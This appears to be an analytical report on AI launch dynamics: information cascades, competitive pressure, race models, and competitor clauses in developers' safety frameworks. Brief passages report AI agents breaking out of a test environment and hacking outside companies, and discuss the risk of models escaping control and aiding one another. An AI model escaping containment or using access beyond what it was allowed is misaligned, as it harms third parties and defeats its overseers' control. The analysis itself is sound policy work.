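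Evidence that a model is dangerous arrives much faster than evidence that it is safe. Under the same assumptions, one harmful incident proves that the model is dangerous, and at a 10% monthly rate there is a 72% chance of an incident within a year. Mass use would expose most dangerous models fairly soon, but only after they had hurt someone. Whether that is an acceptable way to learn depends on how bad the first incident is likely to be and whether the developer can still withdraw the model.

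Several launches together produce evidence faster than one. If six similar models are in use and each would independently cause visible harm in 10% of months, a month without visible harm from any of them multiplies the odds by 1.88, and just over two such months provide as much evidence as a clear test. This is probably the best statistical case for treating a crowded market as reassuring. The argument fails if the harms aren't independent. For example, a determined attacker may need only one of the six models, so the other five would hardly change the chance of an attack.

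Delay is a harder problem. If an attacker needs six months to turn a model's help into a working weapon, the first six months without an attack are no evidence about that danger, because there would be no attack yet even if the model were dangerous. Supporters of gradual deployment can reply that smaller failures usually come first. Suppose close monitoring finds a serious near miss in 30% of months if a model is dangerous and in 10% if it is safe. A month without one multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29, so between five and six such months provide as much evidence as a clear test, even if disasters are much rarer. The failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model were near misses of this kind. But the developer running the model sees them first, and its rivals may never hear of them.

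Frequent launches also leave less time to gather evidence. If a stronger model arrives every three months, its predecessor's record will have multiplied the odds by only 1.37 by then, even at the 10% rate, and some of that evidence won't apply to the more capable model. Altman now wants progress to depend more directly on safety evidence. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November he called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, which would rise as confidence in safety measures grew.

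### Shared tests and double counting

Shared benchmarks reduce how much a follower can learn from its rivals' tests. Suppose that half the time developer 2's test just repeats developer 1's result, and the other half it is an independent test. After a first clear, the chance of a second is 90% if the models are safe and 60% if they are dangerous. The second clear multiplies the odds that the models are safe by 1.5 instead of 4, so the public belief reaches 24 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If developer 3 allowed for this and then got an alarm from an independent test, its odds would fall to 6 to 1 and it would withhold its model.

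Real use partly answers this objection, because users do things that no benchmark includes. Outside assessors also help if they use their own methods. But if every developer hires the same few assessors, the whole industry will share their blind spots.

Even developers with independent tests can count the same evidence more than once. If a rival's system card reports the test result that led to its launch, the launch adds no new evidence, yet both may feel like reasons for confidence. Eyster and Rabin studied how such errors build up. In their main model, each person gets evidence of varying strength and then chooses an action that reveals exactly how confident she is. Rational people in this setting would always reach the truth eventually, but the people in the model make one mistake, forgetting that those before them were also learning from others. The third person counts the first person's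 evidence twice, because the second person's choice already reflected it, and the fourth counts it four times. If the earliest evidence is misleading, later evidence may not be enough to correct it. In simulations, the group became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

Watching others is also no longer guaranteed to leave people at least as well off on average. Eyster and Rabin describe three people who take turns forever and receive new private evidence each time. Each would eventually find the truth alone, but watching the other two makes each of them worse off on average.

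Eyster and Rabin call their model a simplification that surely gets some things wrong, and participants in most cascade experiments gave other people's choices too little weight. But a developer could trust its own tests too much and still give the first company to launch far more influence than the later ones. Later work by Eyster and Rabin, summarised in Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022), found that rational people should imitate others only to a limited degree, because much of what a group does is itself imitation and adds little new information.

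How well an industry learns may therefore depend on whether its members can tell who is copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Bohren in which some people watch those before them and others decide alone. If the watchers know roughly how many others are watching, the choices of those who decide alone eventually correct any wrong cascade. If the watchers greatly underestimate that number, they can become certain of the wrong answer.

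## The case that developers follow because of competition

A developer can follow a rival's launch without having changed its mind about the danger. If waiting would lose it customers, investors and researchers to the rival, it may launch a model it still has doubts about. This explanation fits public statements by the heads of AI companies better than the cascade account does. When the World Economic Forum met in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Rivals' launches do not seem to have reassured either man. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange.

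### A cost of waiting in the six-developer example

In the six-developer example, withholding has a payoff of zero. Suppose instead that a developer loses c if it withholds after a rival has launched. It then prefers to launch if p − 9(1 − p) > −c, or p > (9 − c)/10, which lowers the launch threshold to odds of (9 − c)/(1 + c) to 1. Developer 1 keeps the old threshold of 9 to 1 because nobody has launched before it.

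If c is 2, the threshold for everyone who follows a launch falls from 9:1 to 7:3. Developer 1 gets a clear and launches, which raises the public belief to 16:1. Developer 2 gets an alarm, which lowers its own belief to 4:1. That is still above 7:3, so it launches, though it would have withheld without competitive pressure. It would also have launched after a clear, so the cascade has already started, based only on Developer 1's test.

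Competitive pressure raises the chance of a deployment cascade when the models are dangerous from 4.8% to 20%, which is the chance that developer 1's test wrongly shows a clear. It lowers the chance of a withholding cascade when the models are safe only slightly, from 24% to 20%. With two clears and four alarms, all six developers launch in five of the 15 possible orders, up from one without the pressure.

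At odds of 4 to 1, Developer 2 values its launch at 0.8 − 1.8, or −1. It knowingly launches at an expected loss because withholding would cost 2. As c rises, the developer's own evidence matters less. At c = 9, withholding costs as much as launching a dangerous model, so the threshold is zero and no alarm could change the decision.

With c = 2, however, competitive pressure does not fully explain developer 2's choice. The table shows what developer 2 does after an alarm if it treats developer 1's launch as evidence and if it does not.

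| Cost of withholding (c) | Launch threshold | Learns from the launch (odds 4 to 1) | Ignores it (odds 1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | withhold | withhold |
| 2 | 2.33 to 1 | launch | withhold |
| 5 | 0.67 to 1 | launch | launch |

When c is between 1 and 4, developer 2 launches only because pressure and learning act together. Pressure alone is enough only when c is above 4, meaning the loss from being left behind is more than four times the gain from a successful launch. That seems high for ordinary product competition, though perhaps not for a company that expects the leader to take nearly everything. Less pressure is enough if other people would bear most of the harm. If the developer's own loss from a dangerous launch were 3 instead of 9, pressure alone would be enough for any c above 1.

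*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reasons why the cost might be high. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. Customers who have adapted an AI agent to their habits find switching inconvenient. The paper also cites work by Hagiu and Wright arguing that the advantage from user data can be weak, for instance when a model soon learns all it can from that data. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of c for a frontier developer.

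### What the race models assume

Economists have several models in which firms take risks they would rather avoid, and in most of them no firm learns about danger from a rival. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams race to build a transformative AI and choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a version of this model in which each firm has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions. Precautions slow the firm down, but a disaster may follow the race, and it is more likely if the winner cut safety. Each firm also has some "enmity", which is how much it minds a rival winning safely.

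In a simple example, two evenly matched firms each take precautions that give their AI a 90% chance of being safe, and both know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Each firm values its own safe victory at 1. Enmity is at its maximum, so each values its rival's victory at 0, the same as a disaster, and expects 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If one firm cuts its safety to 80% and its chance of winning rises to 70%, its expected payoff rises to 0.56. The other firm then makes the same cut, which leaves each expecting 0.40 and the world less safe. With no enmity, each firm would value a rival's safe victory as much as its own. The first firm's cut would then have lowered its payoff from 0.90 to 0.83, so it would have kept its precautions.

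Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of those resources to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk in small markets and raises it in large ones.

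A rational firm may join a race even if it expects a loss. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In an invented example, five firms are racing, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm 10. A sixth firm expects to lose 3 if it stays out. If it joins, the risk rises to 31%, but it gets a one-in-six chance of a prize worth 3 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to about 2.8, so it joins. Even a firm certain to win the prize if there is no catastrophe would expect to lose about 1.

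*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition drives firms to deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. It argues that well-designed private liability would deter firms from doing so.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing high levels of risk struggle to coordinate on stopping. Two firms advance a technology, and the chance of a disaster that ruins both depends on whichever is further ahead. A firm gains from continuing as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the disaster rate. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each can immediately see the other stop, there is a limit to how far they go. If news of a stop travels slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first can't expect its rival to respond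 in time. They are certain to race until disaster if each has too little trust that its rival is rational. Secrecy around decisions to withhold models puts AI developers closer to the case where news travels slowly. But disaster in this model comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the model applies more to training than to launches.

Qi's model is the closest to the launch decision. In it, two firms improve their products over time and choose when to release them. The first to launch gets more than half the market. Each firm would like to keep improving its product but gains by launching just before the other, which pulls the launch date forward until leading is worth no more than following. In Qi's main numerical example, the leader gets 70% of the market. A monopolist would launch at time 2.40 and the best time for society is 2.64, but competition brings the launch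 forward to 0.38. By Qi's formulas, the product has reached 32% of its potential quality at that point, compared with 93% at the best time for society. With more firms, the launch comes even earlier.

Two of Qi's assumptions fit dangerous AI poorly. The first is that harm falls steadily as quality rises, but more capable models can help more with cyberattacks. The second, made in the basic version, is that firms bear none of the harm, so no test result could affect their decisions.

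The model also has trouble explaining follow-on launches, because it puts pressure only on firms that could still be first. Once the leader has launched, the follower's best choice is to wait until 2.40, as a monopolist would. The formulas suggest that a firm that launches alongside its rival at 0.38 earns about 0.15, while one that lets the rival go first and waits earns about 0.21. In Qi's own extension to firms of unequal speed, the follower is also under less pressure. Qi nevertheless concludes that both firms launch together, and cites four frontier launches close together in November 2025 as confirmation. Competition can explain fast following only if a follower continues to lose more the longer it waits, for example because customers become harder to win back each month.

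### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. But the more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the greater the chance of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

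The rules fixed the risk, so players could learn nothing about it from an opponent's choice. The experiment is therefore a useful test of whether people will follow a rival into danger without learning that the danger is smaller than they thought.

The analysis covered 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often. Many people in the 90% group still gambled, although two players who both chose Safe throughout a nine-round race would have finished with 59 points each and no risk.

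The opponent's previous move was the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the corresponding estimate in another version of the analysis was not significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

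Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. Copying an opponent's last move may also be retaliation, which is common in repeated games of this kind. Still, the results make it plausible that risk-taking can spread between competitors who learn nothing about safety from each other.

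### What companies say about competition

Anthropic gave the clearest statement of the competition account when it rewrote its safety framework on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new version dropped that commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because its least careful rivals would set the industry's pace and more careful developers could no longer contribute to safety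 research.

By this argument, even a developer that cares only about safety has a reason not to withhold a model, since c can include lost influence as well as lost revenue. But any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most companies probably think this.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for changing its policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the revised policy still allows delay when the company believes it has a significant lead.

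The Chicago model gives some reason to doubt that pausing alone is futile. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In the model, rivals have less reason to hurry when a competitor slows, whereas Anthropic expects them to press on.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. They said no laboratory could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

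These statements are evidence that people inside the companies feel competitive pressure, but blaming competitors is also convenient. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may call for common rules out of self-interest, since such rules would let them keep up without sacrificing safety.

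Most of the statements are also about the pace of development in general, but Qi describes something closer to a reaction to a particular launch. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI and moved resources from other planned products to speed up its response. Citing unnamed industry sources, Qi adds that managers overruled employees who had asked for delays. Qi doesn't identify an alarming test result that OpenAI set aside, so the account shows that the company hurried to respond to a rival, but not that it ignored its own evidence.

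### Pressure combined with learning

In practice, a developer can delay a launch for a few weeks and test again, an option that the simple version of the competition account leaves out by allowing only launching now or withholding for good. With c = 2 and an alarm, developer 2 expects to lose 1 by launching immediately. If it runs a second independent test and launches only after a clear, it expects to lose 0.36. It should therefore accept any delay that loses it less than the difference of 0.64, which is about a third of what it would lose by withholding permanently. A developer under moderate pressure still has good reason to check an alarm, unless even a short delay would cause a large loss.

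Choi and colleagues include a choice of this kind in a model of two firms. Each can launch now or spend a period testing, and a firm that launches a dangerous model withdraws it after the first period. Apply the stakes from the six-developer example, with an 80% chance that both models are safe, and let the second period count five times as much as the first. A firm that launches alone keeps 70% of the market afterwards if its model is safe. A period of testing would reveal any danger with certainty, so neither firm needs to learn from the other. The model's formulas then give these payoffs to a firm:

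| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Wait and test | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Each firm does best by matching its rival, so both might wait and earn 2.0, or both might launch and earn 1.5. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. If the leader kept 80% of the market instead of 70%, launching would be better whatever the rival did. Launching together is attractive partly because of the assumption that two firms sharing the market also share the cost of the harm, which may not hold for a real disaster.

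Learning from a rival can also be a reason to wait. Suppose that testing catches only 80% of dangerous models and the leader keeps just 60% of the market. One firm then launches, and the other does better by waiting to see what happens (worth 1.6 to it) than by launching at the same time (worth 1.5). The firm in this model waits because it can learn from the results of its rival's launch, whereas developer 2 in the six-developer example has a reason to follow because it learns from the decision to launch. A developer that watches its rivals closely could therefore be slower or faster to launch than one that ignores them, depending on whether it relies on the results of their launches or on their decisions to launch.

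Some developers have held back despite the competition. Altman said that OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies. Anthropic voluntarily limited its release of Mythos Preview. Restraint may also win customers. Axios reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, although that dispute was over how its models could be used, rather than a delayed launch.

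These cases are hard to reconcile with a c so high that evidence no longer matters. They fit more moderate competitive pressure reasonably well, especially where the developer was ahead. In the extended example, withholding a model hurts a developer only once a rival launches, so a leader can act on an alarm that a follower would override. It would be stronger evidence against the competition account if a developer got an alarm, watched a rival launch a similar model, and still waited.

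## The case that a rival's launch changes the baseline

A developer can also follow a rival it considers reckless, even if it isn't worried about losing customers. If a model that helps people make weapons is already on the market, a second one may add little to what those people can already do. The developer can doubt that either model is safe and still release its own because it believes that holding back would prevent very little harm.

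Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a chosen baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Companies often prefer to estimate marginal risk because nobody has good data on the absolute probability of a rare disaster. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. A rival's launch makes no difference if the baseline is a world without AI, but if the baseline is whatever is already available, each launch makes the next one look less risky.

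### Added harm in the six-developer example

In the six-developer example, a developer loses 9 by launching a dangerous model. Suppose this loss reflects harm to the public, and a second dangerous model adds only a tenth as much harm as the first. Once developer 1 has launched, developer 2 stands to lose 0.9 instead of 9, so the odds of safety it needs in order to launch fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1. If developer 2 gets an alarm and learns nothing from developer 1's launch, it thinks its model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Those odds of 1:1 are above the new threshold, so it launches.

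This calculation assumes that if developer 2's model is dangerous, developer 1's is too. Suppose instead that when developer 2's model is dangerous, there is a 20% chance that developer 1's is safe, perhaps because it has better safeguards. If developer 1's model is safe, nobody has raised the baseline, and developer 2 would do the full harm of 9. Its expected loss from launching a dangerous model is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.52. The threshold is then about 2.5 to 1, and developer 2 withholds its model.

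A developer in a cascade follows a rival's launch because it believes the rival's model is probably safe. The baseline argument requires the opposite belief, that the rival's model is dangerous, because a safe model would not have raised the level of risk against which the developer's own model is compared.

A second model may also benefit people less if they can already use a similar one. If the public benefit also falls to a tenth, developer 2 would gain 0.1 from a safe launch and lose 0.9 from a dangerous one, so the threshold returns to 9 to 1. A rival's launch justifies taking more risk only if it reduces the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit. A company's revenue doesn't shrink in the same way, so a developer that counts its own revenue but only the marginal harm will launch too readily.

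### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that capability, on four conditions:

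- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one.

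Rivals' launches can also affect OpenAI's decisions through a step to which the four conditions don't apply. Before a launch, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other evidence, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A rival's launch could therefore make the group more willing to approve a model without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a safeguard.

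In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research centre GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit comparisons with rivals' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks they counted. The table shows what each company compared its models with in October 2025 and what the comparison could change.

| Developer | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
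|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | a rival's model past the same threshold with weaker safeguards | the safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Anthropic | a rival's model past, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | the safeguards Anthropic requires |
| Google DeepMind | public models of similar capability with weaker security | the recommended level of security |
| Meta | a world without this particular model | whether the model counts as a critical risk |
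| Microsoft | available tools and information, including open-weight models | the capability level Microsoft assigns |
| Amazon | public research and existing tools, such as internet search | whether the model reaches a threshold |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the new version still describes some precautions as having much less social value unless the whole industry takes them.

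Meta's test is the most permissive in one respect, because a rival's launch can prevent a model from counting as critical. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies launch equally capable models, and either would be enough for a terrorist to make a weapon. If one model were unavailable, the terrorist could use the other. Read literally, the test would therefore count neither model as critical. Williams and colleagues point out that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

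Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its precautions would not have saved him. Some legal systems would still hold every operator liable. A developer that weakened its safeguards after a rival launched might be in a worse position than the mine operators, since it could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen a danger it once guarded against.

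European rules only partly settle whether a developer may rely on comparisons with another company's model. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow comparisons with open models when a developer decides on security measures, such as protection against theft. The Code is less clear about safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack.

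OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, has no competitor clause in its rules for accepting risk. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or withhold the model. Both this document and the Preparedness Framework apply, so a rival's launch presumably can't lower OpenAI's safeguards below what this document requires. The baseline can still move a little, because the lowest tier of cyber risk includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which may come to include rivals' models.

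OpenAI's competitor clause may not last. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical. The company doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December.

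### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has changed its position on competitors more than any other developer. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. Even then, Williams and colleagues note, Anthropic would loosen them only after consulting governments.

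The October 2024 version had a much broader exception, which Anthropic kept in its May 2025 revision. If a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

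In 2026 Anthropic turned this arrangement round. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, including classifiers that guard against such requests. It won't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unilaterally. Instead, an appendix to the latest version, in force since July 2026, makes commitments for three situations:

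- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. It will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell.
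- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt the improvement at a similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Here, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The commitments to delay don't cover a model that meets neither condition, even if it would be very useful for making weapons.

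Anthropic's commitments to delay also leave a gap where the competition is most dangerous. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards but the third has almost none. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in this case, because it isn't alone in the lead and the one careless rival means that not every competitor is safe.

The new policy also reverses the effect of uncertainty about rivals. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that a rival was being reckless. Now Anthropic commits to delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals, so knowing little about them leaves it mostly free. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

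The new policy has some protections that the old one lacked. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute level of risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic added in April that it may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. These rules make it harder to use a rival's launch as an unstated excuse, but they don't limit how much risk the company can accept.

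### What a developer would have to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival must be right about three things: that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than the developer's, and that weakening the developer's safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If the developer were right about each of these 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right about all three 51% of the time.

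Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model needed them. A rival has less information, and the published results it relies on may come from tests that aren't comparable or may exaggerate what a model can do. A company that believes an inflated claim will overestimate the baseline.

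Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and others operate before launch and leave no obvious trace in a model's answers. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge anyone else's reliably.

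Most of the likely mistakes make a company's own release look safer by comparison. The company may overrate its own precautions and underrate its rivals', and competition gives it a reason to do both. Good safeguards are expensive. Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, so a company that decided such measures no longer matter would save a great deal of money by dropping them.

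The argument is stronger when the rival's model is open-weight. Anyone can download it, try to strip out its safeguards and measure what is left, so a developer doesn't have to guess at the first two judgments. Nobody can recall the model either, so the higher baseline is permanent. A hosted model can become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. A developer that had weakened its safeguards because of such a model could then have the most dangerous model available.

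### Which risks add up

Even if a developer correctly concludes that a rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, whether the developer can lower its own safeguards without adding risk depends on the kind of harm.

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist may need only one model. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk to stay the same: bad actors must know about the poorly protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together.

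If 100 people want help with an attack, and all of them know about and can use a rival's model that would help them, a second unprotected model helps nobody new. If only 40 know about the rival's model and the rest are trying a more famous one, weakening the famous model's safeguards could help another 60. Open-weight models can also be awkward to run, so a would-be attacker may prefer the hosted service he already uses.

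The condition about combining models is the least likely to hold. Models have different strengths, so an attacker might use one to plan an attack and another to write the code. Two models with similar average scores could be more useful together than either alone.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has weak safeguards and gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in a million users each year. With 10 million users, it would harm about 10 people a year. If a developer with 50 million users relaxed its own safeguards to the same level, its chatbot would harm about 50 more. This would add to the total harm unless the developer's users would otherwise have used the rival's model.

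The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, two models have a 1.99% chance of at least one escape, and six have a 5.9% chance. The combined chance is lower if a shared flaw would make all the models fail together. But several escaped models might help one another, for example by exchanging code, which could make the outcome worse than several separate escapes. For this kind of risk, a rival's earlier launch is hardly a defence for launching another model.

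### Small increases and moving baselines

A moving baseline can allow a large increase in risk even if every developer measures risk perfectly. Suppose each launch raises risk by 2% over the level left by the previous one, and every developer considers a 2% increase acceptable. After ten launches, risk is about 22% above its original level (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), although every developer has stayed within its limit.

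| Launches | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 2% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 35 | 2% | 100% |

A limit of 10% above the original level would have stopped the fifth launch. Under the moving baseline, no launch is stopped, and the risk has doubled after 35 launches. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Each 2% increase is probably far too small for current tests to detect.

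Standards can also fall suddenly. If one company abandons its safeguards, every developer with a competitor clause has a reason to relax its own at the same time, and the least responsible company sets the level for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this down, since two companies that both kept that promise couldn't undercut each other. But the promise doesn't stop them all from settling for safeguards only slightly stronger than those of a company that made no such promise.

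Some developers use a fixed baseline for part of the decision. OpenAI's threshold for High biological risk asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's biological thresholds uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A rival's launch can't make a model look less dangerous on these tests. The tests determine whether a model needs special treatment, but both companies can still take rivals into account when they decide how strict that treatment should be.

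A fixed baseline also has a weakness, which gets worse with time. Almost any new model is a great help compared with what was available in 2021, so the comparison can no longer distinguish a launch that adds a new danger from one that adds almost nothing. A developer might spend heavily on preventing its model from giving information that anyone can get from an open-weight model. Reporting comparisons with both a fixed and a moving baseline would avoid this, because the first shows how far the total risk has risen and the second shows how much this launch contributed.

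A baseline that moves with competitors needn't lower standards if developers compare themselves with the safest ones. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art, so each improvement raises the requirement for the next. By contrast, the competitor clauses of 2025 mostly compare a developer with a rival that takes fewer precautions. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Anthropic's current commitments to match safer competitors are closer to the transport principle, although they apply in fewer situations.

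### Whether one developer's caution lowers the total

Defenders of these clauses reply that the public cares about the total risk, which one company can't control. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and fears that pausing alone would let its least careful rivals set the pace. It wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

For some kinds of misuse, the reply is convincing. If attackers already know about five unprotected models that can help with an attack, and can easily use them, strong safeguards on a sixth will prevent very little. The developer might do more good by spending the safeguard money on detecting attacks or on research that all developers could use. A policy that forbade moving the money would make the company feel responsible, but it wouldn't make anyone much safer.

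The reply is weaker if rivals respond to what a developer does. Suppose a company relaxes its safeguards and adds 2% to the total risk. If five others with similar clauses then do the same, the total rises by 1.02⁶ − 1, or about 12.6%. A calculation that treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed would count only the first 2%.

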